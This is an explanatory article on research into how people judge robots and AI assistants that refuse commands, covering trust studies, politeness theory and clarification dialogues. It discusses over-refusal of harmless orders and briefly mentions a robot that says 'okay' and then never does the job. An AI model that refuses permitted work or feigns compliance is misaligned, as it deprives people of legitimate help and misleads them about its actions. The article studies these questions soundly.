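# How people perceive and respond to robots and AI assistants that refuse commands

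## What it means for a machine to refuse a command

A machine refuses a command when it declines to do what a person has told it to do. Both robots and AI assistants built on language models, such as ChatGPT, refuse commands, for reasons that range from lacking the necessary skill to following a moral rule. Researchers in human–robot interaction, the field that studies how people and robots deal with one another, ran the early experiments on how a refusal should sound. Many more people have since encountered refusals through AI assistants. Designers of both kinds of machine must decide when it should refuse and what it should then say, knowing that people will judge the machine by its response.

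Suppose a supervisor tells a warehouse robot to lift a crate heavier than the robot's rated load. *When Robots Say No* (2025), which presents a benchmark for robots that sometimes disobey, considers three responses to a similar command. The robot can lift the crate and risk dropping it, express concern that the lift might harm itself or others, or explain that it cannot lift the crate safely but can bring a dolly.

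Before complying or refusing, the robot could also ask whether the supervisor knows what the crate weighs, which is a clarification request. It could say only "no", or say "no" and mention the load limit. Offering a dolly is a redirection, because the robot declines the request and proposes something else. Carrying half the contents would be a kind of partial compliance; an assistant does something similar when it gives general information on a topic and withholds the part it judges harmful.

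"Noncompliance" means any response that does not carry out the request as given. "Refusal" is narrower and means that the machine declines, openly or by implication. An "over-refusal" is the refusal of a harmless or legitimate request, such as when a robot refuses to lift a light crate because it misread the label.

A machine can disobey a command without saying so. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) includes the case of a machine that does not even acknowledge the command. A robot could also say "okay" and then never do the job. In *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’*, Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021) advise caution about that tactic because it raises questions about deception and gives people a false picture of the robot. They may stop trusting or using the robot once they find out.

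### Grounds for declining

For a long time, the main reason robots could give for refusing a command was that they did not know how to carry it out or were not able to. In *Sorry, I Can't Do That*, Briggs and Scheutz (2015) set out to cover the full range of reasons people give, and they list five conditions that must hold before a robot accepts a command. The right-hand column below applies each condition to the crate.

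| Condition | What the robot has to establish | How it could fail in the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Whether it knows how to do the task | It has no routine for lifting crates |
| Capacity | Whether it is physically able to do it, now or normally | The crate is too heavy for its arms |
| Goal priority and timing | Whether it can do it right now | It is already carrying another load |
| Social role and obligation | Whether its role obliges it to do it | The order came from a passing visitor |
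| Normative permissibility | Whether doing it would violate a norm | The crate could fall on somebody |

Briggs and Scheutz also built a working version, in a software architecture that connects a robot's language, beliefs and actions. The program first checks whether the utterance is a directive, and then whether the robot has a plan for achieving what the speaker wants. If there is no plan, the robot says that it does not know how. Next the program determines whether the robot should adopt the goal. If so, the robot tries, and if the attempt fails, the program looks up the cause and includes it in the reply. If the program finds no specific cause, the robot says, "Sorry, I cannot do that."

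The step at which the robot adopts a goal or declines it rests on one rule:

obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ)

Here α is the robot and φ is the goal. The robot takes on the goal if it has an obligation to achieve it and no permission to leave it undone. Obligations come from roles. A supervisor's wish creates one, except for certain goals that only an administrator can order. The robot has permission to leave a goal undone if pursuing it is dangerous, which the program defines as having a possible effect that harms any agent, including the robot. Under this rule, danger cancels the duty to obey rather than forbidding the action, and without that duty the robot has no reason to act.

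In the demonstration, a small humanoid robot called a Nao stands on a desk and sits and stands on command. When the operator tells it to walk forward, it starts to comply, but its sonar detects no surface ahead, and it replies that it cannot do that "as there is no support ahead". When the operator repeats the order, the program has already recorded the lack of support, so the goal fails the safety check before the robot attempts it, and the robot objects that walking is unsafe. The operator then promises to catch it. The program records the promise as an exception to the rule about edges, and the robot walks when it is next ordered to.

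The exchange worked because the robot gave a reason for refusing. A bare "no" would have left the operator guessing whether the robot was broken or had misheard. Still, the demonstration was modest. The robot accepted the promise to catch it without checking that anyone was ready to do so. The function that turns a failed condition into a sentence was hand-coded, and nobody had yet asked ordinary people what they thought of the exchange.

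Few would object to a robot that declines because it lacks the strength or the knowledge. Briggs and colleagues point out in their later review that the unease is about the last two conditions, and they defend both by showing what goes wrong without them. A robot that ignores roles would follow any stranger who says "please follow me". In a care home, it would leave the common room, where it is supposed to stay available, because one resident wants help elsewhere. If a contractor asked for one more plank for the floor, a robot that ignores property would tear a board off the neighbour's fence.

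Their example for permissibility is a robot ordered to walk off a cliff. The person giving the order is either mistaken, in which case an objection alerts them to the misunderstanding, or malicious, in which case it protects whoever owns the robot or depends on it. The argument is good because the robot does not need to know which is true. They acknowledge a drawback, which is that the standards of an organisation or society come to outrank the intentions of the person giving the order, and those standards differ between cultures.

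*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* adds further examples. A robot guide dog stays put when its blind owner says "go", because moving would be unsafe. A nurse robot sets aside a request for a glass of water to attend to a patient in distress. A cleaning robot ignores a spill because another robot is scheduled to clean that floor. An assistant robot will not fetch a beer for a homeowner who is an alcoholic.

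Most of these fit the five conditions fairly well. The beer case fits badly because nobody else comes to harm, the owner has every ordinary right to give the order, and the robot declines for the owner's own good. People are likely to disagree more about refusing for that reason than about refusing because of a blocked road or a full schedule. The same work calls for a chain of command that lets the user override an objection and make the machine comply. That seems reasonable in the beer case but a poor remedy when the order is to hurt someone.

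The conditions also apply to language-model assistants, with some adjustment. An assistant doesn't have a robot's physical limits, but it may lack the information needed to answer a question. The developer's policy largely takes the place of a robot's social role. The permissibility condition applies almost unchanged.

The reason a machine gives for refusing can differ from the reason it refused. The crate example shows this, since "I cannot lift this safely" is partly about strength and partly about danger. Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019) argue in *Tact in Noncompliance* that a robot may do well to appeal to morality even when inability is the more immediate obstacle. A robot that cites inability when told to do something wrong can seem to have no moral objection to it.

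### Face, and why a refusal threatens it

A refusal can offend even when there are good reasons for it. To describe how, researchers who study robot refusals use politeness theory from linguistics. In *Politeness*, Brown and Levinson (1987) noticed that speakers of quite different languages form polite sentences in very similar ways, and looked for the motive behind the similarity.

The central concept is face, the public self-image that a person wants to keep. Positive face is the wish that others approve of who one is and what one wants, and negative face is the wish to act freely, without imposition. Anything said that damages either is a face-threatening act. Criticism threatens the hearer's positive face, and an order threatens their negative face. How serious the threat is depends on the social distance between the two people, their relative power, and how much the act imposes. Asking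 the head of the company for a lift to the airport is therefore a much greater threat than asking a close colleague for a pen.

Speakers can manage the threat by being blunt, as people are in an emergency, by attending to the hearer's positive face with friendliness or praise, by attending to the negative face with apologies and hedges, or by hinting. A robot refusing to lift the heavy crate could say, respectively, "No", "Good idea to clear this aisle, but that one is too heavy for me", "I'm sorry, I'm afraid I can't lift that", or "That crate looks very heavy". All four replies are refusals, but the supervisor would probably not feel the same about them.

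According to Briggs and colleagues, refusing a command threatens the requester's positive face because it expresses disapproval of the desire behind the command, especially when the reason is moral. It may also threaten negative face, because the person can no longer do what they set out to do. Telling the supervisor that the lift is unsafe implies that the order was careless, and it leaves the supervisor with a crate that still has to be moved.

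When one person refuses another, both can lose face. Jackson and colleagues treat robots as having no face needs, so they consider only the threat to the human's face. This makes the designer's problem simpler than that of a person who refuses, who must also protect their own face.

They also draw on a study of refusals between people that Johnson, Roloff and Riffee published in 2004. It found that the obstacles people cite when they turn down a request vary along three dimensions:

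- willingness: "I'd be glad to" against "I don't want to";
- ability: "I could" against "I can't";
- focus on the requester: "you should have planned for this" against "the timing is bad".

One counterintuitive result from this work is that, among refusals that express little willingness, those that make the refuser sound more able pose less threat to the requester's positive face. A likely explanation is that asking a capable person was at least sensible, while asking someone who could never have helped makes the requester look ill-informed.

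The result matters for moral refusals, in which a human typically is able to comply but unwilling. Jackson and colleagues observe that ability and willingness are not clearly separate in robots. If engineers program a robot to be unable to act unethically, "I can't" and "I won't" describe the same fact, and it is unclear whether people interpret its refusal as inability or unwillingness.

One of the main criticisms of politeness theory is that Brown and Levinson claimed too much when they presented it as universal. Robot experiments that rely on the theory therefore need careful interpretation. The participants in *Tact in Noncompliance*, for example, were all in the United States.

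### How researchers measure reactions

Much of the evidence on robot refusals comes from vignette studies, in which people read or watch a described scene and rate it without taking part. The crate scene is one such vignette. In *When Robots Say No*, participants see the supervisor's request and the robot's possible replies, then rate the replies for appropriateness, perceived safety, trust, empathy and perceived risk. They also judge who would be to blame if something went wrong, and a further item covers how well they understood the scene. The benchmark includes a simulated robot that uses a statistical model fitted to these ratings to decide when to refuse and in what style. A cruder robot in the same benchmark refuses whenever the estimated risk passes a fixed threshold, regardless of the person's trust or feelings.

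Vignettes let a researcher change one sentence of the robot's reply and keep everything else the same, without putting anyone in danger. But the participants rating the robot don't need it to carry out the command. Jackson and colleagues, whose own participants watched videos, caution that people may see a robot differently depending on whether they read about it, watch it on a screen or are in the same room with it.

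The crate study uses scales from 1 to 7, while Jackson and colleagues used continuous scales from 0 to 100. On their likeability scale, higher is better, but their politeness scale runs from "not enough" to "too much", so 50 is ideal and 80 means too polite.

Jackson and colleagues first showed participants a one-minute video in which Pepper, a humanoid robot, taught two students the board game Battleship. Before the robot had refused anything, participants already rated it somewhat too polite, with an average of 59.79. A researcher who skipped this baseline could easily have attributed the excess politeness to the refusals that followed. Directness averaged 59.95, so participants found the same robot both too polite and too direct. The researchers say their measure of directness may be at fault. Such ratings have no unit, and the team had found in earlier trials that single ratings were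 hard to interpret. They therefore showed every participant all the versions of the scene so that the ratings could be compared.

To say how strongly the ratings support a conclusion, several of these studies report a Bayes factor. It compares two hypotheses by how probable each makes the data:

Bayes factor = P(data | hypothesis 1) / P(data | hypothesis 2)

A Bayes factor of 1 means that the data favour neither hypothesis. Researchers usually read a value above 3 as evidence for the first hypothesis. A Bayes factor can also support the claim that something made no difference, which a conventional significance test cannot do directly. Jackson and colleagues tested whether the order of the videos affected how much power people thought the student held over the robot. They obtained a factor of 3.056 in favour of no effect, which they called "substantial" evidence.

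The same study called another result, with a Bayes factor of 2.96, "anecdotal". The evidence for the two results is nearly equal despite the different labels. If both hypotheses start out equally likely, a factor of 3.056 raises the probability of the first to 75.3 per cent, and a factor of 2.96 raises it to 74.7 per cent. A Bayes factor also measures only the strength of the evidence for a difference, not its size, so a very large factor can accompany a difference of a few points on the scale.

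## Deciding whether to refuse: obedience, refusal and trust

When an order is plainly unsafe or wrongful, people in the experiments so far have generally trusted or approved of a robot more when it refused than when it obeyed. There were reasons to expect the opposite. In *Constructive Disobedience and Trust in Human-Agent Interaction*, Briggs and Wasylyshyn (2025) point out that people may demand more obedience from a machine than from a colleague, and that any disobedience may make them uneasy. Trust also depends partly on predictability, and a robot that obeys every order is easy to predict.

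Trust in a machine's ability is the belief that it is competent and reliable. Trust in its morals is the belief that it is ethical, open about what it does and well-meaning. A person can have one kind of trust without the other, and a machine's refusal to follow an order may affect the two differently.

### Blocking the emergency exit

Briggs and Wasylyshyn use the term "constructive disobedience" for refusing an order so as to follow a higher rule or the person's underlying intention. They focus mainly on cases where the person would not have given the order if they had had the same information as the robot.

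Sixty unpaid volunteers from two US Navy centres each read about two warehouse robots that a worker was testing remotely. Both robots said "Okay" to the first order and put a pallet in an unused area. The second order was to put a pallet in front of an emergency exit. One robot said "Okay" and did it. The other apologised, said that blocking the exit would violate safety regulations, and did not put the pallet there. The volunteers then rated both robots on three established trust questionnaires and a single question about trustworthiness. The results cover the 55 volunteers who passed at least three of four attention checks.

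| What the volunteers rated | Scale | Robot that obeyed | Robot that refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in its ability | 0 to 5 | 3.62 | 4.27 |
| Trust in its morals | 0 to 5 | 3.46 | 4.26 |
| Willingness to rely on it | 1 to 7 | 2.86 | 4.38 |
| How often trust-related descriptions fit it | 11 steps | 8.63 | 9.63 |
| "Trustworthy" (single question) | 0 to 5 | 2.84 | 3.75 |

All five differences favour the robot that refused, and all are statistically significant. The difference in willingness to rely on the robot is large by the usual standards in psychology. But the refusing robot's score of 4.38 is just above the midpoint of the 1-to-7 scale, so the volunteers were not eager to depend on it. They also wanted a good way to monitor its decisions about as much as they wanted one for the obedient robot.

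Most of the gain in trust in the robot's ability came from competence, on which the refusing robot scored 1.10 points higher. It scored only 0.15 higher on reliability, and the answers varied so widely that this difference could easily be chance. The volunteers rated the obedient robot higher for following directions. They also rated it slightly more predictable, by 0.76 of a step on the 11-step scale, which Briggs and Wasylyshyn call a "predictability penalty" for disobedience. Given the spread of answers, this difference could also be chance, but they had found a similar penalty in an earlier version of the study.

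The refusing robot's largest advantage was in providing appropriate information, where it scored 4.16 steps higher than the obedient robot. This result points to a weakness in the study's design, because the refusing robot also told the worker about the exit, while the obedient one said only "Okay". A third robot that mentioned the exit and then blocked it anyway would have shown how much of the advantage came from the refusal and how much from the warning. Each volunteer also saw the two robots side by side, while someone who meets only the refusing robot has no such comparison.

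### Ten risky requests

Human participants in *When Robots Say No* favoured refusal even more strongly. The 54 participants, mostly aged 18 to 24 and living in Ukraine, read ten short scenes in which someone makes a clearly risky request, in settings such as hospitals, laboratories and offices. For each scene, a participant saw one of the three kinds of reply from the crate example, chosen at random. On a trust scale from 1 to 7, compliance averaged 2.84, refusal that expressed concern 6.11, and refusal that offered an alternative 6.20.

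Both refusals therefore scored more than three points higher than compliance for trust. The two refusals differed by only 0.09, too little to show that people trust one more than the other. Participants judged the refusal with an alternative safest and the one that expressed concern most empathic. The ratings show that people trust a considerate refusal more than dangerous obedience. Participants never saw a bare "no", so the ratings don't show how much they would trust a curt refusal. In a follow-up, *Beyond Justification*, Briggs and Wasylyshyn (2026) suggest that adding constructive elaborations to a refusal's justification may make the robot seem more trustworthy.

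*When Robots Say No* also reports a second set of "trust" figures, which nobody gave as ratings. These come from a simulation in which software robots receive commands from a simulated human partner. The partner's trust is a number that the program updates after each step:

new trust = (1 − λ) × old trust + bonus for a safe outcome − penalty for a safety violation + bonus for an explained refusal

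Here λ is the rate at which trust fades. The researchers estimated the bonuses and the penalty from the vignette ratings and then kept them fixed. In one comparison, a robot that obeyed every command ended with an average trust of 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a robot trained by trial and error reached 0.98 and refused about 19 times per episode. With less familiar partners and harsher conditions, average trust for four trained robots fell to between 0.46 and 0.58.

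These scores are useful for comparing programs, but they are not further evidence that people trust robots that refuse. The formula raises trust after an explained refusal because its designers wrote it that way. It also has no term that directly lowers trust when the robot refuses a harmless command, though a real supervisor whose robot refused 19 times in a session might well lose patience.

### Disobeying a doctor or a commander

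The warehouse worker had no evident reason to want the exit blocked. Refusal is harder to judge when a superior gives an order and means it. *Moral psychology of nursing robots* (Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues, 2023) tested such a case. A doctor tells a nurse to make sure that a patient takes a medicine, because the patient might otherwise be in danger. The patient refuses the medicine, and from what the nurse knows, it is not absolutely necessary. The nurse, either a human or an advanced robot, then medicates the patient by force or disobeys the doctor. Each participant read one version and rated the nurse's action on ten statements, for example that it was morally right or that it was inhumane. The researchers averaged the answers into an approval score from 1 to 7.

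In the first experiment, 135 visitors to a Finnish public library approved more of nurses who disobeyed orders to medicate by force. They rated the robot 0.97 points lower than the human for forcing medication, but rated the two about equally for disobeying. Three further experiments, with 981, 267 and 500 participants, also found greater disapproval of the obedient robot than of the obedient human.

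Two of those experiments tested possible exceptions. In one, the story described the nurse as either skilled or prone to constant mistakes. Participants preferred an incompetent human nurse to follow the doctor's order, presumably because they did not trust that nurse's judgment, but they had no such preference for an incompetent robot. In the other, the doctor giving the order was either a human or an AI, and participants approved of disobedience most when a robot nurse defied an AI doctor.

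Interviews with 30 residents of Finnish care homes, whose average age was 80, suggest why an obedient robot troubled people. The residents heard the version in which the robot uses force, and most reacted with aversion or fear at the patient's loss of control. Many said that a patient could at least ask a human nurse for reasons or appeal to the nurse's empathy. A 73-year-old woman said that a human nurse could also go back to the doctor and ask what the order meant. About two thirds held the doctor or the robot's programmer responsible, and many insisted that the robot was not responsible.

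In the experiments, disobeying the doctor also meant respecting the patient. Laakasuo and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have preferred humane treatment, so the experiments cannot show that people like disobedience for its own sake.

*AI in the Sky* (Malle and colleagues, 2019) reports three surveys about a military dilemma in which the right choice is less clear. Participants judged an AI agent, an autonomous drone or a human drone pilot that had to either launch a missile at a terrorist compound, putting a child's life at risk, or cancel the strike. According to Laakasuo and colleagues, people blamed the human more for cancelling the strike than for launching it, because cancelling breaks the chain of command. They blamed a machine less than a human for disobeying the order to strike, and this difference shrank when neither had to answer to superiors.

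Malle and colleagues' explanation is that people see a machine as less embedded in the chain of command, so they judge it less harshly for breaking the chain. People do not seem to hold machines to a lower moral standard. *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?* (Malle and Scheutz, 2021) summarises research in which people imposed the same norms on human and artificial agents when asked how each should decide.

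Blaming a machine less is also different from trusting it more. People may excuse a machine partly because they do not think a machine can be at fault, which was the view of many of the care-home residents. The strike dilemma is therefore weaker evidence on the designer's question than the warehouse study, but it suggests that defying a superior may count less heavily against a machine than against a soldier.

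### Trust in ability and trust in morals

In the warehouse scenario, refusing improved both kinds of trust. But Soares, Piçarra and colleagues (2023), in *Ethics 4.0*, found a case in which moral approval and perceived competence moved in opposite directions. They adapted the nursing story, leaving out the doctor's order and the use of force. The nurse tells a patient who is refusing medicine why the medicine matters, then either respects the decision or says the patient will have to take it. The 524 participants were mostly Brazilian and Portuguese.

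On scales from 1 to 7, participants found it more morally acceptable to respect the patient's decision (5.16 versus 4.54) and saw the nurse who did so as much warmer (4.88 versus 3.39). But they also saw that nurse as less competent (4.83 versus 5.14) and less trustworthy (5.11 versus 5.37). The last two differences are small, but they count against the idea that people most trust the nurse who makes the choice they morally prefer. Both differences held for human and robot nurses.

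It matters who the robot is refusing. A nursing robot that overrules the patient refuses the patient's wish, but one that gives way arguably departs from its medical instructions, so neither is simply obedient. People may see competence in whichever robot protects someone from physical harm, which would fit both this study and the warehouse study. The warehouse robot protected someone by refusing the worker, and the robot in the nursing story did so by insisting on the medicine. Neither study was designed to test this explanation, and the two differ in many other ways.

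Similarly, Soares and colleagues report that in the original nursing experiments, whether the nurse obeyed the doctor clearly affected participants' moral approval but not how trustworthy they found the nurse.

People can also think well of a robot's judgment while condemning what it did. In three experiments with 3,596 participants, *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* examined robots that had to break one norm to keep another. Participants blamed the robot for breaking the norm but still considered it generally competent to make trustworthy decisions. Trust recovered best when the robot justified its action by naming the norm or value it upheld, instead of only explaining why it acted. The robot that mentioned safety regulations at the emergency exit gave this kind of justification.

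Research on how robots lose trust also supports the distinction. *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025), a study of people working with a robot, found that breaches of integrity reduced moral trust more, while failures of competence reduced trust in performance. This pattern suggests that a robot that knowingly obeys a harmful order should lose mainly moral trust, and that one that refuses because it misread a label should lose trust in its ability. The warehouse results only partly fit the first prediction. The obedient robot lost both kinds of trust when it blocked the exit, and the largest difference was in perceived competence, perhaps because the volunteers thought a capable robot would have noticed the exit.

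An obedient robot that leads someone into danger may regain trust more easily if it failed to notice the danger than if it noticed and carried on. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025), a human or robot partner led participants into a hazard. Some partners explained afterwards that they had failed to detect the threat, while others explained that they had put the mission first and chosen the fastest route despite the risk. Admitting an error repaired every aspect of trust that the researchers measured, but admitting a choice repaired only the partner's perceived ability, and participants continued to doubt its benevolence and integrity. A robot that detects a danger and says nothing because it has orders is closer to the second case. People could therefore lose more trust in the benevolence and integrity of a robot that recognises a hazard but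 always obeys than in those of a robot that cannot recognise the hazard.

### Mistaken refusals and hidden dangers

The robots in the warehouse and in the ten risky scenes were right to refuse, and participants could tell. Designers cannot assume that a robot will always be right to refuse or that people will be able to tell when it is. Researchers have done very little testing of mistaken refusals or hidden dangers.

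Even the warehouse study, which concerns a robot that may know something the worker does not, did not test how people judge a refusal when the danger is hidden from them. The text told the volunteers that the pallet would stand in front of an emergency exit, so their ratings show how the refusal looks to someone who already knows that the robot is right. A worker giving orders from another room would hear only that the robot would not move the pallet because of an exit. If the plan on the worker's screen showed no exit there, a faulty sensor would seem at least as likely as a real hazard.

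A real robot will miss some hazards and refuse some harmless orders. Briggs and Wasylyshyn suspect that enough of these errors could cancel the advantage of well-judged disobedience and make people trust the robot less than one that always complies. When their paper was published in 2025, they were collecting data on robots that make both kinds of error.

Such errors could matter more than the vignettes suggest. Suppose that 10 out of every 1,000 orders in a warehouse are dangerous, and that the robot recognises 95 per cent of the dangerous orders but mistakes 5 per cent of the safe ones for dangerous. It would correctly refuse about 9 or 10 orders and wrongly refuse about 50, so about five out of six refusals would be wrong, even though the robot judges 95 per cent of orders correctly. A worker there would learn that a refusal is usually a mistake, an experience very different from the story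 the Navy volunteers read. The worker would also need the pallets moved, and might dislike the refusals, as people often do when they want something from a chatbot.

One of Laakasuo and colleagues' nursing experiments comes closest to testing a refusal that turns out badly. In some versions of the story, the patient dies the next day from a sudden illness. Participants judged the nurse more harshly when the patient died, whether the nurse had obeyed or disobeyed, and the death did not make them judge disobedience significantly more harshly than obedience. This is mildly reassuring for designers who fear that one bad outcome will turn people against a robot that refused. But the story did not say that going without the medicine caused the death, and the scores measured moral approval. Participants also did not learn that the robot had been wrong about the patient's need, which is the mistake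 designers would worry about most.

Trust may be fairly easy to repair after a single mistaken refusal, if such refusals work like the detection failures that Kox and colleagues studied. It is probably harder to repair after repeated ones. The World Economic Forum (2023) reported on an experiment with 240 participants that compared apologies, denials, explanations and promises as ways for a robot to regain trust. After three mistakes, none of them fully restored it. The experiment covered robot errors in general, so it applies to over-refusal only by analogy. At the error rates above, a worker would encounter a third mistaken refusal within about 60 orders.

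People may also fail to notice that a robot's objection is mistaken. *People Facing Life-or-Death Choice Put Too Much Trust in AI* (UC Merced, 2024) describes simulated life-or-death decisions in which about two thirds of participants changed their minds when a robot disagreed with them. The researchers had warned them that the advice could be wrong, and it was in fact random. The robot did not refuse anything, but people who defer to random advice might also defer to an unfounded refusal. A warehouse robot that wrongly detected an exit behind the pallets could then keep that space empty for weeks because nobody checked.

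## Questioning a wrongful command without weakening moral norms

A robot can mislead people by asking the wrong question before it refuses an order, even though asking first might seem safer for a robot that sometimes misjudges orders. Suppose the supervisor tells the warehouse robot to put a pallet in front of the emergency exit, and the building has two. If the robot asks, "The north exit or the south exit?", it sounds ready to block one of them.

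In *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms* (2019), Jackson and Williams warned that robots automatically asked questions about orders, even orders they would never carry out. In their experiments, people who read or watched such an exchange thought the wrongful act more permissible than they had just before. A robot with the right moral rule can therefore still give the wrong impression if it asks about an order before applying the rule.

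### From an ambiguous order to a changed judgment

A robot that takes spoken orders usually processes them in stages. Jackson and Williams (2020), in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, describe the stages in DIARC, the robot software they worked with. It converts the speech to text, converts the text to a logical formula, and then looks for the objects that the words refer to. If "the exit" fits only one door, the part of the software that manages goals then checks whether the action is forbidden. If it fits two doors, the software used to ask which one the person meant and run the moral check only after the person had answered.

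This sequence is efficient, and it does no harm when the choice is between a red cup and a blue one, since asking is less trouble than fetching the wrong cup. Designers mostly had such tasks in mind. The sequence causes a problem only when a command is both ambiguous and morally wrong.

Jackson and Williams use the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation to explain why the question misleads. According to Grice, people expect one another to ask only for relevant information, and for no more of it than they need. A robot that will block neither exit does not need to know which one the supervisor means, so a listener who assumes the question is sensible will infer that the robot would block at least one of them.

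A later refusal only partly corrects this. In one example, a person tells a robot to punch "the student", and the robot asks whether that means Alice or Bob. When the person answers "Alice", the robot says it cannot punch Alice because that is forbidden. The listener still has no reason to think the robot would refuse to punch Bob.

The last step, that a robot's apparent willingness to do something changes what the listener thinks is right, is the most speculative. Williams, Jackson and Lockshin (2018), in *A Bayesian Analysis of Moral Norm Malleability during Clarification Dialogues*, argue that communities maintain moral norms by following and enforcing them. A member who seems ready to ignore a norm either draws criticism or weakens the norm. Since people often treat talking robots as social beings with moral responsibilities, a robot's apparent willingness might have the same effect as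 a person's.

### Experiments with two computers

Williams and colleagues first tested this with 47 people in the United States. Participants imagined a robot with "some rudimentary ethical training" in front of two computers, both important laboratory equipment, and answered three questions on scales from 1 to 7. They then imagined telling the robot to destroy "the computer" and hearing it ask whether they meant the one on the left or the right. Afterward, they answered the same questions again.

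| Question | Average before | Average after | Bayes factor for a rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would it be permissible for the robot to destroy a computer? | 2.38 | 3.83 | 1069 |
| Would the robot think it permissible? | 3.13 | 4.62 | 1319 |
| Would the robot obey an order to do it? | 4.15 | 5.17 | 1099 |

Participants' own judgments rose by almost a point and a half but stayed just below the midpoint. On average, they became less sure that destroying a computer was wrong, but they did not come to approve of it. Their answers also varied more afterwards, which suggests that some people changed their minds a lot and others hardly at all.

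The Bayes factors are very large, but they only compare answers before and after the question. Everyone read the wrongful version, so the study could not tell whether the change came from this particular question, from any clarifying question, or from being asked the same thing twice. In *Robot: Asker of Questions and Changer of Norms?*, Jackson and Williams (2018) added a control group. Of 60 new participants, 31 read the order to destroy the computer, while 29 read an order to inspect it, followed by a matching question about left or right. Ratings rose more in the group that read about destruction. The Bayes factor for this difference was about 9398 for the view participants attributed to the robot and 107 for their own.

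The 2019 study replaced the text with videos of Pepper, the humanoid robot from the Battleship lesson. In the first clip, a person asks whether a colleague's experiment is still running, and Pepper gestures towards one of two computers and says that it has been running all night. The exchange clearly implies that the computers matter. Participants then rated how permissible it would be for the robot to knock one over, and how permissible the robot would think it was. They gave both ratings again after a ten-second clip in which the person tells Pepper to "inspect" or "knock over" the computer, and Pepper asks which one.

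Of the 60 people recruited, 58 passed the attention check, 29 in each group. The Bayes factors were 331 for the robot's supposed view and 310 for participants' own. Jackson and Williams estimated that, for both questions, the rise in the "knock over" group exceeded the rise in the "inspect" group by about one standard deviation, which psychologists consider large. If the changes followed a bell curve, the average person in the "knock over" group had a larger rise than about 85 per cent of the "inspect" group.

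That estimate is rough because there were so few participants. For participants' own judgments, there is a 95 per cent probability that the true value lies between about 0.5 and 1.6 standard deviations. Even the low end would be a noticeable effect for a question that takes a few seconds to ask.

People who watched someone else give the order shifted about as much as those who imagined giving it themselves. The evidence that the two groups were alike is modest, with odds of about three to one, and the studies differed in other ways. If the finding holds, a robot's careless question to a supervisor could also affect colleagues who overhear it.

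### What could have moved the ratings

The control group does not isolate the effect of the robot's question, because the two groups also heard different orders from the person. Jackson and Williams acknowledge that the order itself could have caused the shift. A polite, reasonable-looking researcher who says "Please knock over the computer" may have a good reason, and a viewer might give that person the benefit of the doubt whatever the robot replies. Jackson and Williams also note that encountering the idea a second time could have made it seem less shocking.

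Their partial answer is that participants clearly thought the act impermissible before they heard the order, but this shows only where the ratings started. *Agency and Influence*, Jackson's (2022) doctoral thesis, suggests a better design, in which participants give their first ratings after the person's order and just before the robot's question. Any later change would then have to come from the question or from rating the act again.

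It is also unclear what participants inferred. They may have concluded that damaging important equipment is acceptable, which would be a change in their morals. Or they may have concluded that these particular computers were unimportant, or that the robot's maker had a good reason to let it knock computers over. They could draw either of these last two conclusions and still believe as firmly as before that people should not destroy valuable property. Jackson and Williams raise these possibilities themselves, and they usually write of a weaker "application" of norms in the current context, which is a narrower claim than the one in their paper's title.

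Participants also rated whether it was permissible for the robot to knock over a computer, but not whether it was permissible for them or anyone else to do so. A person could become more lenient about a machine's conduct in a laboratory but not about people's conduct.

### Checking each meaning before asking

In 2020, Jackson and Williams built a remedy that runs the moral check earlier. When an order has several possible meanings, the program makes a temporary copy of what the robot knows about the world and tries out each meaning there. It rejects a meaning if the action is forbidden, would lead to a forbidden result, or is something the robot could not do, and it records the reason for each rejection. The robot's reply then depends on how many acceptable meanings remain.

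Their demonstration uses a simulated robot with two notebooks, a plastic vase and a fragile vase. The robot is not allowed to destroy anything or to fetch the fragile vase.

| Order | Acceptable meanings | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| "Get the notebook" | Two | Asks whether the person wants the green one or the red one |
| "Get the vase" | One | Announces that it assumes the plastic vase, explains why it cannot get the fragile one, and starts |
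| "Destroy the notebook" | None | Says that it cannot destroy either notebook and why, then waits |

The robot can still ask questions, but only about actions it is allowed to take. In the warehouse, it would say that it cannot block the north or south exit and explain why. If one of the doors were disused and the robot were allowed to block it, the robot would assume that the supervisor meant that door. This approach gives people the benefit of the doubt at little moral risk, since the robot checks each action before taking it.

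If the person meant a third vase that the robot cannot see, the robot will still fetch the wrong one without checking. Jackson and Williams considered making the robot wait for confirmation, but decided that this would slow down honest users too much, except where a wrong guess would have serious consequences. An order such as "Take the thing to the place" could have thousands of meanings, too many for the program to test. The program handles only uncertainty about which object a person means, so a robot that mistakes "brake" for "break" needs a different safeguard.

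Nor does checking first prevent mistaken refusals. A robot that has taken a cupboard for an emergency exit will only refuse sooner.

To test the program, Jackson and Williams showed 80 people in the United States one of two videos. In both, a man alone in the office with Pepper decides he deserves a bonus and asks it to steal the cash box. With the old software, Pepper asks whether he means the green cash box or the red one. With the new software, it says it cannot steal either box because stealing is forbidden.

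People who saw the new version thought the robot more intelligent (Bayes factor 798) and its reply more appropriate (7,691). They were less inclined to think that the robot saw the theft as permissible (12,924). They also rated the theft itself as less permissible, though the evidence for this difference was much weaker (18.7). If a difference and no difference are considered equally likely at the start, a Bayes factor of 18.7 gives a probability of about 95 per cent that there is a difference.

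This last result is more informative than its size suggests because both groups heard the same request, so the difference between them must come from the robot's reply. The experiments with the computers could not establish this. But nobody gave a rating before the video, so the old question may have made theft seem more acceptable, or the new refusal may have made it seem less so. A group that saw the man's request but no reply would have shown which explanation was right. Jackson and Williams therefore say that their method reinforced the norm against stealing "or at least avoided weakening" it.

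The comparison also favours the new program because the old-style video stops after the question, although the robot would have gone on to refuse once the man had chosen a box. Jackson and Williams (2022) concede in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, a later version of the paper, that letting the scene continue might have narrowed the differences. They doubt that it would have removed them, because the man would still have been misled for a moment and because refusing to steal one box does not rule out stealing another. They also note that the new program refuses two turns sooner. These arguments are reasonable, but no data support them yet.

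Designers have reason to make a robot check first, whether or not its question changed anyone's morals. The evidence is strong in every experiment that the question gave people a false idea of what the robot would do. Checking first has few drawbacks, and it made the robot seem more intelligent.

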